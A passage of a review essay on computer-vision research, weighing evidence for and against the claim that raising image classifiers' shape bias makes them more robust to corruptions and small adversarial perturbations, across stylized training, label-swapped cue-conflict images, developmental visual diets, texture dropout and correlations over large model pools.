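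In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) found a similar weakness. They trained one network only on edge maps from the Canny detector, a standard algorithm that marks sharp changes in brightness. They then used it as a teacher for a ResNet-34, which trained on ordinary photographs and learned partly to match the teacher's outputs. The student's shape bias rose modestly, from 0.212 to 0.270. Under very fine-grained noise, it lost 35.5 points of accuracy, compared with 29.6 for a network without the teacher.

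These results refute the claim that every increase in shape bias makes a classifier more robust. Classifiers might still become more robust if they relied on an object's whole form rather than its fine contours.

*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness* (2025) avoids some of this difficulty by varying the number of styles and leaving the outlines alone. It studies semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image as road, car, person and so on. Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues divided street photographs into irregular cells and painted each cell in a different style. A convolutional network trained on ordinary photographs retained 27% of its clean score under corruption. Training on images with a single style left that figure about the same, but 16 styles per image raised it to 54%. The two stylized networks had almost identical shape scores,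 0.77 and 0.79, compared with 0.48 for the original. So a large rise in shape score brought almost no gain in robustness until the images also became more varied.

The same team trained networks on images with the texture smoothed away and the boundaries kept. These networks had the highest shape scores, 0.84 to 0.86, but the convolutional network became only slightly more robust. The scores were high partly because the shape test uses images smoothed in the same way.

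Hamscher and colleagues got different results for a transformer, an architecture that can relate distant parts of an image directly. One style per image was enough for a large gain, and more than four reduced the benefit. The case for variety within each image is therefore strong for their convolutional network but doesn't carry over to every architecture. They also report that shape bias and corruption robustness do correlate among their stylized networks.

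### Retuning a network that already exists

Mummadi and colleagues also asked whether an ordinary network lacks the features it needs for damaged images, or has them but makes little use of them. A network's normalization layers bring feature maps to a standard average and spread, then multiply each map by one learned number and add another. The team froze all the filters in a trained network and retrained only these pairs of numbers. Filters determine which patterns a network can detect, while these numbers mostly turn existing responses up or down.

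For each test, they retuned the network on one type of damage and tested it on the same type. This can't measure robustness to unseen corruptions, and the team presents it only as a way to study what a network has learned. The improvements were large:

| Test | Photograph network, before → after (%) | Edge-map network, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 61.3 → 82.7 | 67.8 → 80.2 |
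| Gaussian blur | 43.0 → 77.3 | 44.5 → 71.7 |
| Frost | 66.6 → 81.0 | 61.0 → 73.7 |
| Pixelation | 78.5 → 87.0 | 70.9 → 74.8 |

After retuning, the photograph network outperformed the edge-map network on all four. Although its filters came from ordinary training and strongly favoured texture, they were the better starting point for handling damage.

Retuning the photograph network on stylized photographs had a similar effect on its use of shape. Its accuracy on stylized photographs rose from 42% to 68%. Its shape answers on the 400 cue-conflict images rose from 63 to 130, and its texture answers on the smaller set fell from 39 to 13. The team infers that ordinary networks learn shape features and corruption-resistant features but give them little weight.

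Hermann and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method. They froze an ordinary ResNet-50 and trained a simple classifier to identify the shape in cue-conflict images from the activity in its last convolutional layer. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. A network that usually classifies by texture therefore still contains much of the shape information. The retuning experiment is slightly less direct evidence, because changing the numbers at every layer also changes what the later filters receive, which can produce combinations of features that the original network never used. Even so, it shows that a network's shape bias can change a great deal without new filters. Shape bias may therefore depend more on how a network weighs its features than on which features it has.

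### Ordinary augmentations

If stylized training helps because it varies the images, varying them without paintings should help too. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, a ResNet-50 trained with well-chosen random noise added to half the images in each batch surpassed almost every earlier defence on ImageNet-C. But noise training also raises shape bias, so this result fits either explanation.

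Hermann and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.195 to 0.622 without stylized images, using ordinary augmentations and longer training. Adding colour distortion, then blur, then noise raised it to 0.258, 0.307 and 0.361. Standard training also crops each photograph at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area, which often cuts away most of an object's outline. Requiring crops to keep at least 64% of the area raised shape bias to 0.487. Applying the augmentations more often and training three times as long produced the rest of the increase. Clean accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

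Making training images more varied can also reduce shape bias. Random crops add variety, but a ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 0.195, compared with 0.284 for one trained on central crops. An augmentation's effect on shape bias depends on what it disrupts. Colour distortion and noise make surface appearance less reliable, while tight crops do the same to outlines.

Hermann and colleagues tested these networks on sketches and stylized images, not on corruptions. The accuracy gains did not closely follow shape bias. Colour distortion alone raised accuracy on sketches from 22.4% to 28.1%, while shape bias rose only slightly. When shape bias later increased from 0.487 to 0.622, accuracy on sketches did not improve further.

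Golpayegani and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes for each of 39 augmentations, including blur, rotation, simulated weather and changes in brightness. They then tested the networks on 17 sets of altered images. Five sets made up a "style" group (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, stylized images and cue-conflict images), and the other 12 made up a "noise" group, each with a different kind of degradation, such as noise or blur. As shape bias rose, accuracy on the style group usually rose and accuracy on the noise group fell.

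The result for style is partly circular, because that group includes the cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias, which a network gets right by naming the shape. The fall on the noise group is not circular, and it is the opposite of what Geirhos and colleagues' argument would lead us to expect. But it is only a correlation among networks whose augmentations differ in many other ways. Accuracy on one group is also only loosely related to accuracy on the other. One type of grid distortion raised accuracy on the noise group from 43.0% to 48.7% but barely changed it on the style group (28.9% to 29.3%), while shifting images vertically raised accuracy more on style (to 32.6%) than on noise (to 44.4%).

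Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, suggest an explanation of such differences that doesn't involve shape: an augmentation helps most against corruptions that look like it. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using all 512 combinations of nine common augmentations. They described each augmentation and corruption by the average change it made to a trained network's internal features, then measured the distance from each corruption to the nearest example the augmentations produced. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6. For instance, overlaying shifted copies of a photograph produces an image much like one with motion blur, and networks trained on such images did better on motion blur.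 Only a small fraction of the training images had to resemble the corruption for training to help.

This account also implies a limit on what varied images can do. Several augmentations designed for robustness worked considerably less well when Mintun and colleagues tested them on new corruptions that looked unlike those in ImageNet-C. If stylized training works the same way, its benefits may depend on how much a corruption resembles a change of style. That would fit the results of the original network trained only on stylized images, which did well on noise and contrast but badly on blur.

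All these experiments change the training images and the shape bias together. Training on identical images, labelled either by shape or by texture, changes the shape bias without changing the images.

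## Do other ways of raising shape bias also raise robustness?

*Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that learning to use shape improves robustness, because it compared networks that differed only in how their training images were labelled. Other methods have raised shape bias much further, in one case almost to the human level, but they also change the training images themselves, which makes it harder to attribute their robustness gains to shape.

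### The same images with different labels

Li and colleagues picked pairs of ImageNet photographs at random and used AdaIN style transfer to give one photograph the texture of the other. One result has the shape of a chimpanzee and the texture of a lemon. Because the texture comes from a photograph and not a painting, it also points to a class, so the image can take either label. A shape-label network learned to call this image a chimpanzee, and a texture-label network learned to call it a lemon. A soft-label network learned a weighted mixture of the two:

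label = γ × (shape class) + (1 − γ) × (texture class)

The team set γ to 0.8, which makes the correct label 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. All three networks also trained on ordinary photographs. The team made new cue-conflict images throughout training, so the networks did not see exactly the same ones, but the same random procedure produced them all.

The team ran most of its own corruption and attack tests on the soft-label network. That network's mean corruption error was 67.5 with ResNet-50 and 58.9 with the larger ResNet-152, compared with 75.0 and 67.2 for the ordinary networks. Its accuracy on clean photographs was also higher, by 0.5 and 1.2 points. Doubling the length of ordinary training raised clean accuracy by only 0 and 0.5 points, so extra training does not explain that gain in accuracy. The team did not report how robust the longer-trained networks were.

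Gavrikov and Keuper later tested all three ResNet-50 networks on the same benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent and, for corrupted photographs, retained accuracy in brackets. The attack is projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.5/255.

| Labels on the cue-conflict images | Shape bias | Clean | Corrupted | Sketches | Renditions | Stylized (16 categories) | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
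| No such images | 0.21 | 76.15 | 41.12 (0.54) | 24.09 | 36.16 | 37.12 | 18.39 |
| Texture | 0.20 | 75.27 | 41.82 (0.56) | 24.28 | 36.76 | 35.50 | 16.83 |
| Shape | 0.28 | 76.21 | 47.60 (0.62) | 27.92 | 40.64 | 64.50 | 25.18 |
| Shape and texture | 0.26 | 76.89 | 48.28 (0.63) | 28.42 | 40.77 | 56.00 | 25.99 |

Training on cue-conflict images with shape labels raised accuracy on corrupted photographs by 6.5 points, compared with 0.7 points for the same kind of images with texture labels. The two networks' accuracy on clean images differed by less than a point. Both had seen equally varied images, so variety can't explain the larger gain, and the labels matter. Shape labels also helped more than texture labels on sketches, renditions and attacks.

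It is less clear that the labels raised robustness by raising shape bias. The shape-label network's shape bias is only 0.07 above the baseline, and there is only one network for each labelling scheme, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary if training were repeated. A shape bias of 0.28 is also not enough by itself to produce this robustness. Another ResNet-50 in Gavrikov and Keuper's collection, trained on very weakly attacked images, has the same shape bias but scored only 41.91% on corrupted photographs. The soft-label network had slightly less shape bias than the shape-label network but did slightly better on every test in the table except stylized images.

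The shape-label network's ability to use shape seems to have grown much more than its preference for shape. Its accuracy on stylized images rose from 37% to 65%, though those test images also came from AdaIN, which gives the network some advantage. The shape preference may have stayed low because the team applied style transfer at half strength, which probably preserves some of the first photograph's texture. The network also kept separate normalization settings for photographs and cue-conflict images, and the team tested it with the settings for photographs.

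Someone could still defend the variety explanation by pointing to the labels. A network learns to ignore texture if the chimpanzee keeps its label while its texture changes, but it learns to ignore shape if the label follows the texture. The texture-label network therefore wasn't trained to ignore style, which Mummadi and colleagues' explanation of robustness requires. So these results rule out the idea that varied images help whatever their labels, but they don't show whether the benefit comes from ignoring style or from using shape. The two are hard to separate because a network that ignores texture has to classify by something else.

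The soft-label network, which did best on corrupted photographs, was much better than the ordinary network at using shape and also slightly better at using texture. Li and colleagues tested the use of texture by retraining the last layer of each network to recognise materials such as fabric and glass from photographs. The soft-label network scored 75.8%, compared with 74.6% for the ordinary network, 73.3% for the shape-label network and 79.2% for the texture-label network. The team also varied γ, which sets the weight on shape, but reported only clean accuracy, which peaked at a γ of 0.7. Their results therefore don't show whether robustness rises steadily with the weight on shape.

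### Training with a child's eyesight

The largest increases in shape bias come from Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. Newborns see a blurred, faint and nearly colourless world, and their sight improves over years. The team collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to alter training photographs, which progress from a newborn's view to an adult's as training continues. All tests used unaltered, sharp images or damaged versions of them.

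The visual diet blurs each image by an amount inversely proportional to visual acuity at the age being simulated. In an image 100 pixels wide, the blur is 4 pixels wide at 20/600 vision and 0.4 pixels wide at 20/60. The diet also mixes the colour image with a grey copy, and the share of colour grows from 0 to 100%.

Contrast takes more explaining. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones that carry large areas of light and dark to fine ones that carry detail, and each has a certain power. The diet deletes every wave whose power falls below a threshold that depends on age:

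T(t) = P × β × (1 − C(t)) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here t is the simulated age in months, P is the power of the image's strongest wave, and C(t) is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the threshold at birth, and λ controls how fast the threshold falls. In the team's balanced version, β is 0.0001 and λ is 150. If C is 0 at birth, the threshold is 0.0001 of P. If C has reached 0.9 by 200 months, the threshold is 0.0001 × 0.1 / 1.33, or 0.0000075 of P, about one-thirteenth of its value at birth. When C reaches 1, the threshold is zero and nothing is deleted.

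Lu and colleagues chose three versions for further study. DVD-P favours accuracy and ages the network by four months per epoch, DVD-B is balanced and uses two months, and DVD-S favours shape and uses one. The simulated age reaches 25 years after 75 epochs in DVD-P, 150 in DVD-B and 300 in DVD-S. Training lasts 300 epochs, so DVD-S trains on altered images for almost the whole run.

The main tests used ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and a clean accuracy of 62.99%. DVD-P raised shape bias to 0.70 and clean accuracy to 65.03%. DVD-B raised shape bias to 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of clean accuracy, and DVD-S raised shape bias to 0.90. These shape bias scores are medians over the 16 shape categories, so they are only roughly comparable with scores that pool all the answers. Shape bias also rose substantially on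 ImageNet and in eight other architectures, including transformers.

The networks also seem to recognise shape better. Lu and colleagues tested networks on 6,874 pictures in which a scene, such as a market or a forest, is arranged to form the outline of an object. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden object in 8.7% of the pictures, a network trained on stylized images in 14.3%, and DVD-S in 36.2%.

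The gains in robustness are also large. The team damaged images in 16 ways, four each of noise, blur, weather and loss of quality (such as pixelation), at five severities. At high severities, averaged over three training runs, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on quality damage. DVD-B was less accurate on clean images, so its advantage is even larger when measured as the share of clean accuracy retained. In most tests, robustness rose with shape bias from DVD-P to DVD-B to DVD-S, though this comparison has only one run per version.

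### What else the visual diet changes

We would expect this orderly increase if shape bias caused robustness. But the versions with more shape bias also trained for more epochs on degraded images, and that training might make a network robust even if shape bias had no effect.

The diet is largely a form of frequency filtering. Blur removes fine waves, and the contrast threshold removes weak ones. In natural images these are often the same waves, because most of the information sits in the coarse ones, as Gavrikov and Keuper note. A network trained this way has to classify without faint, fine detail, which several kinds of test damage destroy or disturb. JPEG compression, for example, saves space mainly by discarding weak, fine waves, much as the contrast threshold does. The account by Mintun and colleagues, in which training helps most against corruptions that resemble the training images,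 could therefore explain part of the gain. The gain on noise is harder to explain this way, because noise adds fine detail instead of removing it, but a network that has learned to do without fine detail may also be less disturbed when that detail is wrong.

Lu and colleagues also trained networks on single parts of the diet. Shape bias reached 0.73 with only the contrast schedule and 0.41 with only the blur schedule. The contrast schedule raised shape bias the most and also brought the broadest gains in robustness, which gives some support to the shape account. The blur and colour schedules helped against some kinds of blur and JPEG compression but did little against noise or weather, which fits the resemblance account better. Each single-part network comes from one run and sees different training images, so the comparison isn't enough to tell which account is right.

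In another control, which came closer to a decisive test, the team shuffled the ages so that a network trained on the same range of blur, contrast and colour in random order. This network had clearly less shape bias than the one trained in chronological order, so the order of the images affects how much a network relies on shape. But the team reported only the shuffled network's shape and texture choices, not its robustness. The case for shape would be much stronger if the shuffled network was also less robust, because the two networks differed in little except order. If it was just as robust, the degraded images would look like the cause.

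### How strong were the attacks?

Lu and colleagues also report a large gain in robustness to attack. Under projected gradient descent, DVD-B scored 39% and the ordinary network 11%. Under the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the full budget in a single step, they scored 40% and 17%. The diet alters images only during training, so the gain is unlikely to come from a filter that hides the network's weaknesses at test time.

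The perturbations, however, were tiny. The stronger of these two attacks could change a pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.26/255. That is about half of Gavrikov and Keuper's limit of 0.5/255 and a sixteenth of 4/255, one of the limits Lu and colleagues used to train networks for comparison. DVD-B still misclassified 61% of images under this attack. The results show that the diet makes a network less fragile to minute changes, but not that it withstands attacks of the size researchers normally use to test a defence. Lu and colleagues also report no attack designed specifically against this kind of training.

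Lu and colleagues ran three further tests that add Gaussian, uniform or salt-and-pepper noise to the image. They call these black-box attacks, meaning attacks that do not use the model's internals, but because the noise is random, the results are better read as evidence of corruption robustness. At the highest noise level, DVD-B was about 50% more accurate than the ordinary network on Gaussian and uniform noise and about three times as accurate on salt-and-pepper noise.

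This affects the comparison with adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked images. The team trained such networks with attack budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. These networks did well against the gradient attacks but worse than DVD-B against the random noise. DVD-B was about twice as accurate on the strongest salt-and-pepper noise, and it matched or beat them on most natural kinds of damage, though not on JPEG compression. Adversarial training also took 4.6 times as much computing time. Lu and colleagues call the diet a competitive alternative. That claim is fair for damaged photographs, but tests with such small budgets can't establish it for deliberate attacks.

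Li and colleagues used a much larger budget, 16/255, but only with the single-step attack. Their soft-label network scored 27.4% and the ordinary network 17.1%. In Gavrikov and Keuper's tests, projected gradient descent reduced an ordinary ResNet-50 to a similar 18.4% with a budget 32 times smaller. A good score against a single large step is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attack that adjusts its direction over several steps.

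### Suppressing texture inside the network

The methods so far change the training images. *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead changes how the network's early layers are trained. Ordinary dropout sets randomly chosen outputs to zero during training so that a network can't depend too much on any of them. Informative Dropout does this more often where the image is repetitive, as in fur or plain sky, and less often at edges and corners.

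It measures repetitiveness by comparing each small patch p with its neighbours p′:

I(p) = −log Σ exp(−‖p − p′‖² / 2h²) + constant

The sum runs over the neighbouring patches, and h sets how close two patches must be to count as similar. A patch that resembles its neighbours gives a large sum and a low information score I. The chance of dropping the corresponding output is proportional to exp(−I/T), where T is the temperature. If a patch of fur scores 1 and a patch on the ear's edge scores 3, at a temperature of 1 the fur's output is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to be dropped as the edge's. At a temperature of 10 it is only 1.2 times as likely, which is close to ordinary dropout. After this training, the team fine-tunes the network on clean images and tests it, both without the dropout.

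Shi and colleagues measured reliance on shape with shuffled photographs rather than cue-conflict images. Mummadi and colleagues later used shuffled photographs too. With a 4 × 4 grid, the ordinary network scored 93.0% and the new network scored 79.9%, which suggests that the new network relied more on overall shape.

The benefits of Informative Dropout were clearest for changes in how an object is depicted. These were tested on PACS, a set of photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. A ResNet-50 trained only on the photographs scored 36.7% on sketches and 34.3% on cartoons. Informative Dropout raised these scores to 54.3% and 41.4%, but the gain on artworks was only 0.4 points. Starting from a network trained on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet gave a higher score on sketches, 58.7%, but a slightly lower one on cartoons, 40.0%.

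The results on damaged photographs were mixed. The team applied 18 corruptions, at the mildest severity, to Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 object classes. Accuracy improved on twelve corruptions and fell on six, with an average gain of less than half a point. It rose by 3 to 4 points on all four kinds of noise (from 66.4% to 69.6% on Gaussian noise) but fell on all four kinds of blur (from 66.0% to 62.5% on defocus blur). The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet also did better on noise and worse on blur. Shi and colleagues suggest that blur distorts shapes, while most other corruptions mainly damage texture. If so, relying more on shape makes a network more vulnerable to blur, a common kind of damage, and we should not expect it to help against corruption in general.

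The new network's advantage against attacks disappeared as the attack budget grew. Under projected gradient descent with 20 steps on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network scored 55.3% and the new one 59.4% at a budget of 1/255. The scores fell to 8.0% and 12.4% at 2/255, and both were nearly zero at 8/255.

To find out how much shape bias is best, the team also varied the temperature to produce networks that relied on shape to different degrees, trained them on photographs, and tested them on artworks, cartoons and sketches. In each case, accuracy rose and then fell as reliance on shape increased, and the best level, which they call a "sweet spot", differed between the three. This is evidence against maximising shape bias, but the tests covered only changes in how objects are depicted, and the best level for noise or attacks might be different.

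Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, tested two training penalties meant to encourage a ResNet-18 to use shape. Frequency regularization penalizes the early layers for responding differently to an image and a blurred copy of it. Contrastive regularization penalizes the network if its internal descriptions of two images from the same class are far apart, on the assumption that members of a class share a shape more than a texture. On CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, average accuracy rose from 68.33% to 68.60% with the frequency penalty and to 69.13% with the contrastive one.

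These gains are small, and the contrastive one seems to reflect better classification in general. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.82% to 86.19%, so retained accuracy barely changed (0.81 before and 0.80 after). The frequency penalty raised average accuracy on blur from 70.9% to 72.8% but lowered it on noise from 51.5% to 49.6%, roughly as expected from training against blurred copies. The team left measuring shape bias to future work, so despite its title, the paper offers no evidence about whether shape bias improves robustness.

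### Learning from a camera that records change

Kihara and colleagues measured both shape bias and robustness. Besides the edge-map teacher, they used a teacher network trained on recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness and so picks out edges and contours. With this teacher, the ResNet-34 student's shape bias rose from 0.212 to 0.375 and its accuracy on sketches rose from 23.7% to 28.1%, but its clean accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%.

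On ImageNet-C, the student kept more of its clean accuracy than the ordinary network under severe JPEG compression, but less under severe pixelation, which breaks up edges. It was also sensitive to changes in contrast and to elastic stretching. It did better than the ordinary network against attacks with perturbations of up to 1/255, the largest size the team tried.

Two further comparisons suggest that the gain against attack did not depend on shape. The team trained another student from a teacher that had learned from imitation event data, made by subtracting one altered copy of a photograph from another. This student resisted attack slightly better than the event-camera student, but its accuracy on sketches was 3.2 points below the ordinary network's. The team also retrained the ordinary network and the event-camera student for 300 epochs with stronger augmentation. The event-camera student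 was still 2 points more accurate on sketches, but it no longer had an advantage under attack, because the stronger training had made the ordinary network robust to changes that small.

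## Does shape bias predict robustness across many trained models?

Researchers can also test the claim without training anything new, by checking whether, across many existing networks, those with more shape bias are more robust. The result depends on which networks they compare, so shape bias is not a dependable sign of robustness. Among networks trained with data augmentation, shape bias and accuracy on corrupted photographs mostly rise together, but among adversarially trained networks, accuracy falls as shape bias rises.

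### Forty-eight versions of one network

Gavrikov and Keuper made the most carefully controlled comparison of this kind. They collected 48 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in training. One is the ordinary baseline, 15 had adversarial training with different perturbation budgets, and 12 had data augmentation. Ten followed modern training recipes, which combine well-tuned optimizers with stronger augmentation and, often, longer training. Six began with contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels to represent altered copies of the same photograph similarly. The last four are three that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylized images and one whose filters kept random values.

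Gavrikov and Keuper held the architecture constant so that it wouldn't confound the results. Even a different activation function, the simple operation that each unit applies to its input, can change them. Earlier studies had often mixed architectures, and many of the correlations they reported disappeared under this control. Gavrikov and Keuper also excluded networks trained on outside images, because those images might resemble the test images. They ran every test themselves on one system, because published scores often come from inconsistent resizing and cropping.

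They sorted the tests into four groups and averaged each network's accuracy within a group:

| Group | Tests |
|---|---|
| In distribution | ImageNet's validation photographs, the same photographs with corrected labels, and a newer replica of the set |
| Robustness | ImageNet-C with 19 corruptions, ten further corruptions designed to look different, and ImageNet-A (naturally hard photographs) |
| Concepts | ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and stylized photographs from 16 categories |
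| Attack | Projected gradient descent with 40 steps and a budget of 0.5/255 |

For each group, Gavrikov and Keuper calculated Spearman's rank correlation with shape bias. This compares the order of the networks on two measures and runs from −1, when the orders are opposite, to +1, when they are identical. They then used a permutation test, which shuffles one of the two orders many times and counts how often the resulting correlation is at least as strong as the original. They called a result significant if this happened in fewer than 5% of the shuffles.

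The only regular pattern across all 48 networks was that clean accuracy fell as shape bias rose. The only networks with a clean accuracy above 79% were nine of those trained with modern recipes, and their shape bias was about 0.2 or lower. All five networks with a shape bias above 0.6 had a clean accuracy below 64%. But a high shape bias doesn't always come with a large drop in accuracy. One network was trained with both AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of a photograph, and DeepAugment, which distorts photographs by passing them through a randomly altered image-processing network. It had a shape bias of 0.52 and a clean accuracy of 75.8%, almost the same as the baseline's 76.15%.

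Among the adversarially trained networks, performance first rose with shape bias and then fell. On the concepts group and under attack, the best of them had a shape bias of about 0.5. On ImageNet-C the rise was slight, from 40.9% accuracy with a budget of zero (ordinary training) to 42.1% with a very small budget, and accuracy then dropped to 28.8% with the largest.

Most of that drop reflects worse classification in general. Retained accuracy on ImageNet-C stays between 0.53 and 0.57 in all 15 networks, while shape bias rises from 0.21 to 0.72. So after accounting for clean accuracy, more than tripling shape bias by this method had little effect on robustness to corruption.

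Among the other 33 networks, shape bias correlated only with the concepts group, and only moderately. Some correlation is expected there because the group includes stylized photographs.

Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that shape bias can't by itself explain how well a network copes with new kinds of images. Their study supports that conclusion, but its correlations are less certain than they would be with 48 independent networks. As they acknowledge, the adversarially trained networks differ only in the type and size of the attack. These networks are therefore closer to one method at 15 strengths than to 15 separate methods, and a permutation test that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence.

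The two researchers repeated the analysis on ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. These networks were also trained only on ImageNet, using methods from five earlier projects, and the results were consistent with those for ResNet-50. The findings are therefore less likely to be specific to convolutional networks, though the ViT-B/16 networks covered a much narrower range of training methods.

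### How the choice of networks decides the sign

Six of the 48 networks are enough to show how strongly the result depends on which networks are included. Ranks in the table run from lowest to highest.

| Network | Shape bias (rank) | ImageNet-C accuracy, % (rank) | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern recipe (torchvision V2) | 0.17 (1) | 50.0 (4) | 0.62 |
| Baseline | 0.21 (2) | 41.1 (3) | 0.54 |
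| AugMix | 0.30 (3) | 50.8 (5) | 0.65 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 (4) | 59.5 (6) | 0.79 |
| Adversarial training, budget 8/255 | 0.72 (5) | 28.8 (1) | 0.53 |
| Stylized images only | 0.81 (6) | 39.8 (2) | 0.66 |

When there are no ties, the rank correlation of n networks is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a network's two ranks. Here the differences are −3, −1, −2, −2, 4 and 4, and their squares add up to 50. The correlation is 1 − 300/210, or −0.43, so more shape bias seems to go with less robustness. Without the last two networks, the two orders differ only in that the baseline and the modern recipe change places. The squares then add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or +0.80.

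Neither number is strong evidence alone. Four networks can be ranked in only 24 orders, and 8 of those give a correlation of at least 0.80 in either direction, so chance would produce a result this strong a third of the time. But the same reversal appears in larger groups. The rank correlation between shape bias and ImageNet-C accuracy, calculated from Gavrikov and Keuper's scores, is +0.60 among the 12 augmented networks and −0.88 among the 15 adversarially trained ones. Across all 27, it is −0.43. A researcher could therefore conclude that shape bias predicts either more or less robustness to corruption, depending on which group they tested.

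The correlation also depends on how robustness is measured. It changes from −0.43 to +0.26 when the six networks are ranked by retained accuracy instead of accuracy, mainly because the network trained only on stylized images moves from second-worst to second-best.

Even among the augmented networks, where the link is positive, shape bias poorly predicts how robust a particular network is. A network trained on noisy photographs has a shape bias of 0.51 and one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has 0.52, but the first scored 44.4% on ImageNet-C, 15 points lower than the second.

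### Why 624 models gave the opposite result for clean accuracy

Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, examined a much larger and more varied pool of 624 ImageNet models. The pool includes convolutional networks and transformers of many sizes, with clean accuracies from about 60% to 90% and shape biases from about 0.1 to 0.6. Models with stronger shape bias tended to have higher clean accuracy, with a Pearson correlation of 0.45. A linear fit on shape bias therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy (0.45² ≈ 0.20).

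The team also estimated how many units in each network's second-to-last layer represent shape and how many represent texture. They did this by showing the network pairs of images that shared either a shape or a texture and measuring how similar its responses were. The share of units that represent shape correlated with clean accuracy at 0.57 and with the usual measure of shape bias at 0.66. The positive link between shape and clean accuracy therefore doesn't depend entirely on cue-conflict images.

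The most accurate model in the pool, a very large EfficientNet trained with the Noisy Student method, also had the highest shape bias, above 0.6. Oliveira and colleagues infer that training for accuracy also raises shape bias, so special methods for raising it may be unnecessary. But this doesn't always happen. In Gavrikov and Keuper's networks, modern training recipes raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76% to about 80%, while its shape bias stayed the same or fell.

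Both correlations can be correct because the models in the two pools differ for different reasons. The ResNet-50 models differ only in training. Adversarial training raises shape bias and lowers clean accuracy, while the modern recipes do roughly the reverse, so the correlation is negative. In the pool of 624, many of the differences come from architecture and the amount of training data. A larger model trained on more data may be both more accurate and more shape-biased than a small one, even if the training methods that raise shape bias lower accuracy within each architecture.

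Kim and colleagues found both patterns in one study using the same cue-conflict images. Among 32 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, those that preferred texture were more accurate, but among different architectures trained in the same way, those that preferred shape were. They regard the contradiction as a fault of the cue-conflict test, and with their own measure of preference, the results favour shape in both pools. A faulty test may be part of the explanation, but the correlation could change sign between pools even if the test were sound.

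The correlation also varied between architecture families in Oliveira and colleagues' pool of models. It was 0.78 among ResNeXt models, which are related to ResNet. Among standard vision transformers it was 0.22 and not statistically significant, so shape bias would be of little use in predicting which of two such transformers is more accurate.

Oliveira and colleagues tested only clean accuracy, so their study does not show that shape-biased models are more robust. They left robustness to new kinds of images and to attack for later work.

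### Robustness across 326 models

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) scored a mixed pool of 326 existing models on nine qualities, including clean accuracy, shape bias and three kinds of robustness, each measured by how much accuracy a model retained. Models with more shape bias tended to have higher clean accuracy, retain more accuracy under attack, and do better on images from other domains.

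The last of these correlations is partly due to the choice of test images, because the images from other domains are renditions, sketches, stylized photographs, edge drawings and silhouettes, most of which lack the object's natural texture. It is little evidence of how well a model would classify images with noise or fog.

A correlation across 326 models can't establish Hesse and colleagues' claim that increasing shape bias "improves" accuracy and robustness, because the models also differ in size, architecture and training data. Their comparisons of matched groups are more informative. Each row below compares otherwise similar models before and after one change. The differences in corruption robustness are averages over quite varied models, and most are not statistically significant.

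| Change | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Retained accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training data, convolutional networks | 0.29 → 0.33 | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| More training data, transformers | 0.39 → 0.42 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
| Learning without labels first, then full training on ImageNet | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| Adversarial training | 0.29 → 0.72 | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.66 → 0.62 |
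| Training on images paired with text | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.62 → 0.60 |

More training data slightly raised shape bias, clean accuracy and corruption robustness, so all three will tend to rise together in a pool of models trained on datasets of different sizes. The two changes that raised shape bias most did not improve retained accuracy on corrupted photographs. Pretraining without labels produced one of the larger improvements but left shape bias almost unchanged. If shape bias were the main source of corruption robustness, the changes that raised it most should have improved robustness more.

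More data doesn't always raise shape bias, either. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional photographs. It generally performed better than the baseline, but both had a shape bias of 0.21.

One result in Hesse and colleagues' data looks like a measurement problem. Models trained with three modern recipes, A1, A2 and A3, retained on average only 4 to 6% of their clean accuracy on corrupted photographs. Hesse and colleagues suggest that this training makes networks fit ordinary photographs too closely. But when Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 trained with each recipe, the networks retained 64%, 61% and 53%. Hesse and colleagues averaged over many architectures, but a gap this large probably comes from how the images were prepared or the tests were run. Their correlations include these models, so any that involve corruption robustness may be unreliable.

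### Blur, elastic stretching and animals

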